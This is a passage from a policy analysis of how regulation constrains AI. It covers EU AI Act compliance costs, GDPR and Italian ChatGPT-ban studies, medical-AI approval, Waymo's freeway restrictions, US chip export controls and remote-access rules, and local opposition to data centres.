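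The €400,000 figure is easier to defend. CEPS thinks Mueller added €330,000 and €71,400, which together are the highest estimate of the first-year cost of a new quality management system. Mueller confirmed that the figure included such a system. Commission staff replied that most companies making AI already had one and that counting it would be "misleading", according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’*.

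Both sides are describing real companies. A maker of medical devices must have a quality management system anyway, while a start-up with eight employees and a tool for ranking job applicants probably doesn't. If $a$ is the cost of the five requirements, $Q$ the cost of setting up the quality management system and $n$ the number of high-risk products that share it, the first-year cost per product is

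$$c(n) = a + \frac{Q + 71{,}400}{n}$$

With the numbers from Renda and colleagues, this gives very different results for different providers.

| Provider | First-year cost per product |
|---|---|
| Has a quality management system and already follows common good practice | €18,700 |
| Has a quality management system but does none of the other work yet | €29,300 |
| Needs a new quality management system for 20 products | €42,500 to €49,300 |
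| Needs a new quality management system for one product | €293,700 to €430,700 |

Some work may appear twice in these sums, because good documentation is also part of quality management. Even so, the highest figure for the same law is 23 times the lowest.

Newer figures seem to differ for the same reason. In March 2026 DIGITALEUROPE (2026) cited a Commission analysis in which a small or medium-sized firm pays up to €319,000 initially and up to €150,000 a year after that. An analysis on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform puts the cost at €301,200, or €229,444 if the firm uses publicly funded innovation hubs and testing facilities. Both estimates are close to the cost of a new quality management system for a single product. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, gives a range of only €23,850 to €40,400 per system and attributes it to the Commission without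 naming the document. That range is for companies already subject to product-safety and quality rules, which would normally have a quality management system.

The true cost for a start-up could be lower or higher than all of these figures. Renda and colleagues also quote an expert who thought an organisation of 100 people could set up a quality management system for €80,000 to €160,000. But they left out legal advice, for which they found fees of €250 to €1,600 an hour. A hundred hours of advice would cost €25,000 to €160,000, which might exceed everything in the table of requirements.

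Companies that use AI pay very little of this directly. CEPS points out that only providers need a quality management system, although Mueller wrote of a firm that "deploys" a high-risk system. If the provider of the hiring tool paid €430,700 and passed it on to 200 customers, the supermarket chain would pay about €2,150 more in the first year, which is unlikely to change its decision. For a start-up with three customers, the same €430,700 could make the product not worth launching, and employers would have fewer tools to choose from.

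The Omnibus is meant to address this problem. The EU extended a simplified form of quality management to small and medium-sized firms, when previously only firms with fewer than ten employees could use it, according to Taylor Wessing's account of the proposal. Nobody has yet estimated how much this saves.

### What Europe's privacy law did

The closest test of how European firms respond to a broad technology law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) used seven years of records from a large cloud company to compare the change in European customers' cloud use with the change among similar American customers, who had the same technology but mostly did not have to follow the GDPR. Relative to the American firms, European firms reduced the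 data they stored by 26% and their computing by 15%.

To turn this into a cost, Demirer and colleagues estimated how firms combine data and computing. They found that firms behaved as if the price of data had risen by about 20% on average. Data and computing were strong complements, so firms that kept less data also had less use for computing.

Production costs rose far less than 20%, because data are a small part of what most firms pay for. If data made up 1% of a firm's costs, a 20% increase in data costs would raise its total costs by 0.2%. The GDPR was also partly meant to reduce data storage. A company that deletes old customer records it never used has complied with the law and lost almost nothing.

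Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, used the 20% figure in a speech in September 2025 and called for a pause in the AI Act's high-risk duties. A year earlier, in *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024), he had counted around 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators of digital networks, and argued that this burden holds back innovation. These counts don't measure how large that effect is. Draghi also blames a divided market, scarce capital and expensive energy, so his report doesn't support the view that regulation alone holds Europe back. The finding on the price of data is good evidence that the GDPR raised one cost, but weaker evidence that it stopped firms from using AI.

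Smaller businesses seem to have reacted more strongly. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Many of the apps that disappeared had few users, so their loss did little harm. The fall in new apps matters more, because nobody can predict which ones would have become popular. Using a model that accounts for this uncertainty, Janssen and colleagues estimate that the GDPR reduced both the use of apps and their value to consumers by about a third in the long run.

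That estimate is less reliable than the cloud study's. Most apps are available to Europeans, so there was no large group of apps unaffected by the GDPR, and the result depends mainly on comparing the periods before and after it took effect. Anything else that changed in the app store in 2018 could account for part of the estimated effect.

The app study and the €300,000 estimates both suggest that fixed costs could keep small AI providers out of the market. But the AI Act will probably have a smaller effect than the study found for apps. Someone who makes an app as a hobby may give it up over a few days of legal work, while companies that sell hiring or credit software have paying business customers and usually some lawyers. The GDPR also covers nearly every firm that holds personal data, whereas the Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk.

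The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016, but the number of new apps fell sharply only after the law took effect two years later. If AI providers behave in the same way, most of their response to the high-risk duties will come around December 2027, and the limited response in 2026 is a poor guide to its eventual size.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator announced an order against ChatGPT, and OpenAI blocked Italian users. It restored access on 28 April, after adding privacy notices, a way for people to object to the use of their data and an age check. The changes were small enough to make in four weeks, so losing access was probably a greater burden on Italian users than compliance was on OpenAI.

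*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) uses hourly records from the code-sharing site GitHub to compare the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban and then recovered. Searches for tools that hide a user's location increased, which may explain the recovery.

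A year later the same two economists published *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a larger analysis of more than 36,000 GitHub users. Less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The earlier finding of a 50% drop therefore looks less reliable. The models of early 2023 were also much worse at programming than those of 2026, so losing access today would probably reduce productivity more.

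Investors may have reacted too. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that shares of Italian firms whose work was more exposed to generative AI returned about 9% less during the ban than those of less exposed firms. That is a very large difference for a four-week ban on one chatbot. Investors may have feared more bans, or the exposed firms, many of them in technology, may have done badly for another reason.

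The Italian studies measure the effects of suddenly losing a useful tool, so they are more relevant to the American order against Anthropic's models than to the AI Act's high-risk duties. They also show that a national ban does little when users can get round it in a few minutes. A bank or hospital could not have got round the ban, because its own lawyers would have stopped it.

### Medical AI

In most countries, a company needs permission before it can sell AI for diagnosing patients. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI by mid-2025, most of them for reading scans. It authorised nearly all of them through a route that requires the company to show its device is about as safe and effective as one already on sale.

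The FDA took about three months to review IDx-DR, the first device to diagnose patients without a doctor's interpretation. That was much less time than the device took to develop and test. IDx-DR looks for eye damage caused by diabetes. *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System* (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) reports a 2017 trial on 900 patients in ten clinics, in which the device correctly identified 87% of those with the disease and 91% of those without it. The company applied in January 2018, and the FDA granted the application in April.

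The company ran the trial partly because the FDA demanded it, but hospitals and insurers would want similar evidence before trusting a machine with a diagnosis. The FDA often demands less evidence than they might, and for most products it has demanded less than a cautious doctor would. *Not All AI Health Tools with Regulatory Authorization Are Clinically Validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) examined 521 authorised devices and found no published clinical validation for 43% of them, and randomised trials for only 22 devices.

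Breast cancer screening in Sweden is a clearer example of the need for evidence limiting how fast AI spreads. In a trial of 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues (2023) found that AI support reduced the work of reading scans by 44%, with at least as many cancers detected. The AI product already had European approval, but doctors also wanted to know whether it would miss cancers that show up between screenings. To find out, they had to follow the women for two years, a period that no change in the law could have shortened.

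Permission also does not guarantee use. Kevin Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, searched billions of American insurance claims from 2018 to 2023. Only AI for heart disease and for diabetic eye disease had more than 10,000 claims, although the FDA had by then authorised over 500 devices. Claims miss devices that hospitals buy without billing insurers separately, so actual use was higher. Still, the low counts suggest that something other than FDA permission kept most authorised devices from spreading quickly.

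Software that writes up notes from a doctor's conversation with a patient generally needs no FDA authorisation, while software that finds disease in a scan does. In *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Poon and colleagues (2025) surveyed 43 American health systems. All were at least working on adopting note-taking tools, and 90% had deployed AI for scans in at least part of their organisation. The need for authorisation had not kept scanning tools out of these systems, though few reported much success with them.

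Europe may have a tighter limit, because it relies on private testing organisations called notified bodies. In 2021 Renda and colleagues found that suitable ones were "in extremely short supply" and lacked the expertise to examine AI software. Meanwhile, a new law on medical devices moved almost all medical software into classes that need outside assessment. A manufacturer can pay every compliance cost and still have to wait for an assessor. The AI Act would add to the assessors' work from August 2028, although the Omnibus lets some existing notified bodies assess AI under both laws for a transitional period. The number of qualified assessors caps how much medical AI can be assessed, and more chips or more willing hospitals would not raise that cap.

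### Driverless cars

California's decision on 11 November 2026 to bar Waymo's driverless cars from freeways was the most visible case of rules stopping the use of advanced AI. Several of the cars had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, reported no collisions or injuries. Its cars kept running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

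Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, although California's order had no force in Arizona or Texas. The company might have wanted to keep other regulators from acting, but it also had a fault to fix. By the end of November it had issued two safety recalls, one still without a remedy (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). So freeway rides would probably have stopped for some time even without the order. The order matters more for when they resume, because Waymo can't decide that alone in California.

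Waymo's earlier history also suggests that permits did not hold back its freeway service. In March 2024, California's utilities commission allowed it to carry paying passengers on freeways, but Waymo spent the next 20 months testing and did not open freeway rides to the public until November 2025. It started freeway rides in Phoenix at the same time, although Arizona had asked for far less paperwork.

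Safety evidence takes long to collect because serious crashes are rare. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without killing anyone to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. Americans then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If driverless cars had the same rate $F$, the chance of no death in $n$ miles would be $e^{-Fn}$. To be 95% confident that their rate is lower, that chance must be at most 5%, so

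$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{F} = \frac{3.0}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275\ \text{million miles}$$

By June 2026 Waymo, the industry leader, had analysed slightly over 270 million driverless miles, so it was only just reaching this distance after more than fifteen years of work. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so evidence about them is available sooner. Waymo found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Even though Waymo did the analysis itself, this is strong evidence for the conditions in which the cars did most of their driving. It is much weaker evidence for unusual events such as a closed freeway.

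A cap on the number of cars can slow the collection of this evidence. If each car drives 50,000 miles a year, 500 cars need 11 years to cover 275 million miles, while 2,500 cars need about two. A regulator who keeps the fleet small until it has proved safe may therefore wait many years for that proof. California dealt with this problem by issuing permits in steps, so that each stage of driving produced evidence for the next.

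If the 82% reduction in injury crashes is roughly right, delaying a permit means more injuries as well as fewer rides. On trips where human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes, driverless cars would have had 180, so delaying a permit for those trips would mean 820 more injury crashes. The same calculation would be misleading for freeways until Waymo has driven enough miles on them. A single bad crash could also set the industry back further than a pause. General Motors' driverless company, Cruise, lost its Californian permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise stopped service nationwide within days, and General Motors gave up on the business a year later.

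In some places, regulation is clearly the limit. In early 2026, New York still required a licensed person in every self-driving car, so Waymo could not offer the service it already ran in other American cities. A federal rule caps exemptions for cars without standard controls, such as a steering wheel, at 2,500 per manufacturer a year. The cap constrains companies with purpose-built cabs, but Waymo avoided it by using vehicles with ordinary controls.

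### When clear rules speed adoption

California's permits are among the strictest in the United States, yet about two thirds of Waymo's roughly 2,500 cars operated there in late 2025. Rich, crowded cities probably attracted the company more than the regulations did. But a company can plan more easily when strict rules set out known steps, as California's did, than when there is no route to a driverless service at all, as in New York.

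The best measurements of this effect come from medical devices. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) compares how long the FDA took to approve the first high-risk device of each type with how long it took to approve later ones. The first took 7.2 months (34%) longer. Stern estimates that such a delay adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing a device to market. Approval times had little to do with how new the technology was, but they became noticeably shorter once the FDA published objective guidelines on what evidence it wanted.

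This is better evidence for clear instructions from a regulator than for regulation itself. The devices needed approval with or without guidelines, and the guidelines only told companies how to get it. The European standards for high-risk AI should work the same way, so the EU's failure to produce them on time may have done more harm than the duties they were meant to explain.

A stronger version of the argument is that rules create demand by making customers trust AI. In *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), companies interviewed about the Act mostly welcomed a common European framework and thought it would strengthen public trust. This was a prediction, since the duties for high-risk systems had not begun. Companies with such systems also had trouble finding out how to comply, especially if they built on open-source models. According to an analysis for the UK government, compliance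 costs alone give an incomplete picture, and the effects to study include consumer trust and market uncertainty.

The American managers in the experiment by Lee and colleagues planned to use less AI after reading about regulation, which suggests that regulation does not produce a large and immediate gain in trust. But the managers were thinking about their own duties, and a customer deciding whether to accept an AI's decision on a loan might react differently. This should be testable from December 2027. If a lack of trust is holding European customers back, AI tools for hiring and credit should gain users once their providers can show compliance, and the gains should be largest where people now trust the tools least.

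## Rules that work by limiting compute

The rules on hiring tools, medical software and driverless cars limit how people may use AI that already exists. Export controls and building permits act earlier, by restricting access to chips and the building of data centres. A Chinese developer that can't get Nvidia's chips because of American law is short of compute, and so is a cloud company whose new site is waiting for a county's approval. In both cases a rule causes the shortage. An analyst who treats such a case only as a problem of compute supply will recommend more factories, when the remedy may be to change the law.

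If Washington dropped its chip controls, Chinese developers could have many more chips within months, but the world's total would hardly grow because TSMC and the memory makers are already working at capacity. The controls therefore tightly limit China's supply, while globally they mostly affect who gets a fixed number of chips. Refusing a building permit, by contrast, can reduce the world's computing capacity, unless the builder finds another site.

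### How the chip controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the export controls. It can stop a Taiwanese factory from supplying China because American law covers foreign-made chips whose production depends on American technology. The department used its export powers against Anthropic's models in June 2026, but since 2022 it has used them mainly against hardware.

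| Date | What the United States did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences to send China the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them | Nvidia designed slower chips for China |
| October 2023 | Tightened the limits on chips and machines | Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip again |
| December 2024 | Added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Huawei drew on stockpiles and smuggled parts |
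| January 2025 | Announced worldwide licensing, the "AI Diffusion Rule" | The next administration declined to enforce it |
| January 2026 | Began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips | Chinese firms ordered more than two million H200s |
| November 2026 | Required licences for chips in foreign data centres that rent to Chinese firms | Asian data centres looked for American customers |

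The controls on chipmaking machines work slowly, because they limit how many chips China can make for itself in later years. The 2023 version covered more types of machine and extended the licence requirement to 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

The 2026 rule on the H200 loosened export controls. BIS had been refusing nearly all applications for chips of this class, but from 15 January it judged them case by case, on conditions that include testing in the United States and proof that American customers have enough supply, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The rule also caps sales to China at half the volume shipped for use in the United States. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More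 AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the cap allows up to about one million chips, while AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* puts the figure as high as two million. Nvidia doesn't publish its sales in enough detail to show which estimate is right.

The difference matters because China has so little compute. AI Frontiers estimates that the United States has 9 to 12 times as much. If three quarters of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 were in the United States, as the Institute for Progress' estimate implies, China had between 1.0 and 1.3 million, probably less than OpenAI alone. A million H200s would have roughly doubled China's total. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that the number of chips sold is what matters, since more chips bring better products, more revenue and more money for research.

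The Chinese government added to the American limits on its developers' chip supply for some weeks in 2026. In early March Nvidia stopped making H200s for China because it was waiting for Beijing to approve the imports. It announced a restart later that month, once it had the approvals.

### Renting chips in other countries

Until November 2026 a Chinese developer could legally use advanced chips over the internet even though it could not legally buy them. BIS required a licence to send such chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever it operated, as its guidance confirmed in May (BIS, 2026). But a Malaysian company could buy the chips, install them in its own building and rent them to a customer in Beijing. According to *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026), Chinese firms came to dominate this rental market in South-East Asia.

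The rule of 19 November 2026 aims to close this route. In announcing it, BIS (2026) said that remote access should follow the same limits as physical shipment. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or other embargoed countries. Significant means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is

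$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760\ \text{H100s}$$

That many chips draw little more than a megawatt. They would need just over a year to perform $10^{25}$ operations, the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A Chinese firm can still rent enough compute below the threshold to run a small service or some experiments, but not to train a competitive model. It can't avoid the threshold by spreading the work over several buildings, because BIS adds up the compute in data centres that share a workload over a network.

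Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule gives data centres already serving Chinese customers above the threshold 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the buyer or user has its headquarters in the United States.

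Several Chinese developers expected the change and tried in early November to rent Nvidia capacity abroad before Washington acted, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, reportedly approached providers in Europe (Hess, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, 2026). The new rule also applies there because it covers the chips worldwide.

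Within days of the rule, data centres in South-East Asia that had counted on Chinese tenants began offering their capacity to American buyers, according to the founder of a compute exchange cited in *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (The Business Times, 2026). His company's index put the price of renting a B300 at $7.72 an hour at the end of October and $7.19 on 24 November. But the price had started to fall in October, before the rule existed, so the rule explains at most part of the drop.

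### What Chinese developers say they lack

Executives at Chinese AI companies have complained about chips more than about money. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that the ban on advanced chips was. In November 2025 Tencent told investors that it would spend less that year than planned because it could not get enough AI chips. Justin Lin, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, whereas OpenAI could devote an enormous amount to research.

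The shortage has also affected users. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscriptions within days because it could not meet demand, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026). In November, DeepSeek reportedly cut off long conversations and set daily caps for people who don't pay (Lim, 2026, *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*).

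Anthropic imposed similar limits in the spring despite having full access to Nvidia's chips, so such limits alone don't show that export controls are to blame. Chinese companies also have less money. Kyle Chan told the House committee on China that the country's AI laboratories are short of compute because of both export controls and limited capital. Alibaba planned to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

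The H200 orders suggest that capital was the looser of the two limits. Two million chips at the reported price of $27,000 each would cost $54 billion, as much as Alibaba's whole three-year plan. Some of those orders were probably padded, as is common in a shortage, but even half of them would be a very large purchase for companies short of money. Tencent's statement also suggests that capital was the looser limit, because a firm short of cash doesn't usually underspend its budget.

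Estimates of how long the controls delay new models are much weaker. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites people familiar with Moonshot, who said the company expected the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it lost all its overseas compute. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, and one source expected the new rule to push it into 2027. Both forecasts come from unnamed people and were made when the rule was a week old, and a company that wants licences has reason to describe the damage as severe.

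If Moonshot is right, the consequences would be easy to underestimate. If it launches each model three months behind the best closed one, and the leaders improve at a steady pace, then launching every six months keeps its newest model three to nine months behind, or six on average. Launching every twelve months raises the maximum to fifteen months and the average to nine. Each launch would look as impressive as before, but users would spend more of the year with an old model.

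Chinese developers were about three months behind the leading closed models at the end of 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long models that anyone can download took to match scores that closed models had reached earlier. The best of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind on 3 December. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a lag of about four months, based on both Epoch AI's index and Mozilla's own analysis of the length of tasks the models can complete.

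The three-month lag is a bad measure of what four years of export controls have done, because it also depends heavily on a developer's skill and priorities. Amazon's Ergo, the best American model of the same kind, was 177 days behind with no export controls to hold it back. The lag also doesn't show whether a company has enough chips to run its model for millions of people, since a benchmark needs only one copy. Moonshot had to turn subscribers away after its Kimi K3 came close to the leading American systems. So far the controls seem to have limited deployment by Chinese companies more than the quality of their best models. They have done less to limit the spread of the models, because anyone outside China with suitable chips can download the weights and run them.

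### Smuggling, domestic chips and distillation

The best-documented recent case of banned chips inside China also involves Moonshot. According to documents obtained by Bloomberg, it signed a deal to rent 32 servers with B300 chips there (Stan (2026), *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). Moonshot disputes the documents' accuracy. Such servers usually hold eight chips each, so the deal would have covered about 256 chips, which is useful for experiments but far too few to serve the public.

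The total is much larger and very uncertain. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a 2025 report from CNAS, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If that middle estimate is right and the chips were about as powerful as an H100, they would have supplied more than a tenth of the compute China had at the end of 2025. CNAS now wants exported chips to include a way to verify their location, which a bill before Congress would require. It also proposes selling HBM only to approved chip designers, because so few companies have a legitimate use for it.

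Chinese factories supply less compute than Huawei's announcements suggest. CEPA reports that Huawei aims to make 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026, three times the maximum that an American official thought it could make in 2025. But David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. He cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei's 2026 output would equal between 62,000 and 160,000 Nvidia B300s, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. Domestic production therefore can't replace imports soon, although it would matter more if Chinese engineers found a way around the controls on HBM and chipmaking machines.

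Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, is probably the most effective of the three for development. It lets a developer skip many of the experiments that the stronger model's makers had to run. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) and concluded that the practice was becoming more sophisticated and could undercut the chip controls. One American official told Reuters that Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people who know the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. In July, American critics accused Moonshot of using both distillation and controlled Nvidia hardware to build Kimi K3, according to *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026).

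Distillation doesn't reduce the chips needed for inference, since a distilled model needs as many to serve its users as any other model of the same size and design. It also depends on access to the stronger model. OpenAI and Anthropic have improved their safeguards against distillation, and a source told The Business Times that this is part of the reason GLM-5.5 is late. If so, private companies' defences helped delay a Chinese model before the new government rule had any effect. Z.AI has meanwhile tried to manage with less. GLM-5.4, which it released on 23 November, has 750 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and Z.AI says it performs like models three or four times its size.

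### Whether chips for China mean fewer for Americans

CNAS calls the allocation of chips "zero-sum", meaning that every chip sold to China is one fewer for the United States and its allies. Its best evidence is that Nvidia switched TSMC capacity from H200 to Vera Rubin chips in March 2026. American companies had already ordered the Vera Rubin chips, so the same factories could evidently serve either country.

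The Institute for Progress sets out when this reasoning holds for new chips. Chinese and American orders must share an input, that input must be scarce, and the amount that China gives up must otherwise go into chips for Americans. It thinks all three were true in 2026, and goes further, arguing that the United States loses more compute than China gains. An H200 contains six stacks of HBM and a B200 contains eight of the same type, so the memory for 100,000 H200s would be enough for 75,000 B200s. Each B200 has nearly 2.3 times the processing performance of an H200. The American loss per H200 exported is therefore

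$$\frac{6}{8} \times 2.27 \approx 1.7$$

times what China gains. This is an upper limit, as the Institute for Progress acknowledges, because it assumes that the supply of memory can't grow at all and that every freed stack goes into an American chip. If only a share $f$ of the memory did so, the loss would be $1.7f$, which exceeds China's gain as long as $f$ is above 59%. With about three quarters of the world's AI compute in the United States, that condition was probably met.

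The claim is much weaker for chips that Nvidia has already made. In late 2025 Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s while customers waited for 3.6 million of the newer Blackwell chips. Limited electricity may explain this. A megawatt supports about 75% more computing with Blackwell chips than with H100s, and the H200 uses about as much power as the H100. A company with Blackwell chips on order and too little power would rather wait for them than buy H200s, so it loses nothing if the H200s are sold to China instead.

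That exception had probably shrunk by the end of 2026. At the $5 an hour that SpaceX was asking for H200s in November, a $27,000 chip would earn back its price in about seven and a half months of constant use, not counting electricity and the rest of the server. At least one American company would very likely have wanted the stock on those terms.

The zero-sum claim also fails if the capacity would otherwise have gone to phones, or if powered buildings become scarcer than chips. Over several years, it fails because Chinese orders give TSMC and the memory makers more reason to build factories, so a chip sold in 2026 may add slightly to the supply in 2029. CNAS doesn't count this effect, which was probably too small to matter in 2026 given how cautiously manufacturers expanded after 2022.

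### Permission to build a data centre

In the United States, the rules that limit compute are mostly local. A data center builder needs permission to use the land, environmental permits for generators and sometimes for water, and a connection to the electricity grid.

| Step | Who decides | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning | City or county | A few months on suitable land, a year or more if neighbours object |
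| Air permit for large generators | State or local agency | Up to a year from a complete application |
| Full federal environmental review, mainly on federal land | Federal agency | A little over two years |
| Grid connection | Electricity company or grid operator | Often one to three years, up to seven in Northern Virginia |
| Construction, for comparison | The builder | Two to three years |

Much of this work can happen at the same time, so the longest step sets the opening date. If construction takes two and a half years and the grid connection takes three, the connection delays the opening by six months. In Northern Virginia, where the utility Dominion warned in 2024 that large sites could wait seven years for a connection, the delay could be four and a half years.

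Zoning is usually quick unless a project becomes controversial. Until March 2025, Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centres, let builders go ahead on suitably zoned land without a vote. It now requires a vote on each project. Neighbouring Prince William County approved a huge complex, the Digital Gateway, in December 2023. In August 2025 a judge cancelled the approval because the county had not given proper notice of the hearing, so the developers had spent 20 months on plans without valid permission.

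Regulation is only partly responsible for the wait to connect to the grid, because equipment and generation are scarce too, but the queue's rules determine who waits. Where joining the queue is cheap, developers apply in several places for a single data centre, and utilities have to study every request. In 2025 the utility AEP Ohio began requiring large data centres to pay for at least 85% of the power they had asked for, whether or not they used it, and the requests in its queue fell from 30 gigawatts to 13. The stricter rule probably shortened the wait for developers who meant to build.

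Some companies avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating their own power, but their generators may then need an air permit. In Memphis, xAI ran gas turbines at its first Colossus site for about a year before the county issued a permit in July 2025. For Colossus 2, it put turbines just over the state line in Mississippi, where the authorities let temporary units start without a permit.

China has much less trouble with power. It added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, several times what the United States added. A Chinese developer is far more likely to lack Nvidia chips than electricity.

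### The votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, by CNBC's count. They sided against data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, a small town in North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) says opponents were worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

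Forty-one places are very few in a country with more than 3,000 counties and many more towns, so the direct effect on supply is probably small. The one-sided results matter more, because other councils can learn from them what their own voters might want. Any effect will also be delayed. A site that lost its vote in November 2026 would probably not have opened before 2029, and by then TSMC's new factories should have made chips less scarce. Refusing a site could reduce computing capacity much more once chips are plentiful than it does while they are short.

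There are no good estimates yet of how much capacity these votes stopped, but researchers have counted earlier cases. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, found that local opposition had blocked American projects worth $18 billion and delayed others worth $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. In the following three months, it found that projects worth $98 billion were blocked or delayed. The news site Heatmap counted at least 25 projects that developers cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, four times as many as in 2024. Together they would have used 4.7 gigawatts, about two and a half times what OpenAI was using at the end of that year.

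Both counts probably overstate the compute lost. Developers announce more projects than they build, and a project blocked in one county still counts as blocked if it moves to the next and opens on time. However, neither count includes sites that developers never proposed because they expected opposition. The International Energy Agency estimated in its 2025 report *Energy and AI* that grid problems put about a fifth of planned data centres worldwide at risk of delay. That is a larger effect than local opposition has had so far.

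### Whether builders move elsewhere

A developer whose data centre is rejected by one local council can often find another that will approve it. The Institute for Progress (2025) points out that companies can put the data centres they use for training almost anywhere with enough power, and recommends building on federal land, where local governments have little control. Distance is a small problem even for inference, because a signal crosses the United States in well under a tenth of a second and people often wait several seconds for a model's answer.

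In August 2025, for example, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre called Project Blue, partly because of the water it would use. The developer kept the site, which lay outside the city limits, switched to a cooling system that needs far less water and arranged its electricity with the local utility. The rejection changed the design and probably delayed the project by some months, but did not stop it.

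Developers also protect themselves by applying in several places at once. If each of three towns has a 60% chance of saying yes, the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.4^3 = 94\%$$

This makes any one refusal less important, but the three chances are not really independent if national opinion turns all the towns against data centres.

Moving gets harder as the good alternatives run out of grid capacity. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency reported that projects planned in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceeded what their grids could support (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, 2026). Many builders had gone to Texas and the Nordic countries to escape queues elsewhere. Ireland had largely stopped connecting new data centres around Dublin, but in December 2025 it agreed to connect them if they supply enough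 generation or storage of their own to match their demand.

Asia has the clearest case of a whole industry moving. Singapore paused approvals for new data centres from 2019 to 2022 because they used so much of its electricity and land. Builders went across the strait to Johor, in Malaysia, which then had almost no data centres and became one of the fastest-growing sites in the world. Singapore's pause did little to limit computing capacity in the region. Since 19 November 2026, however, the American licence rule has covered chips for local operators in Johor. It also covers Singapore, so they can't avoid it by moving back there.

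## Skills, organisation and demand as limits on adoption

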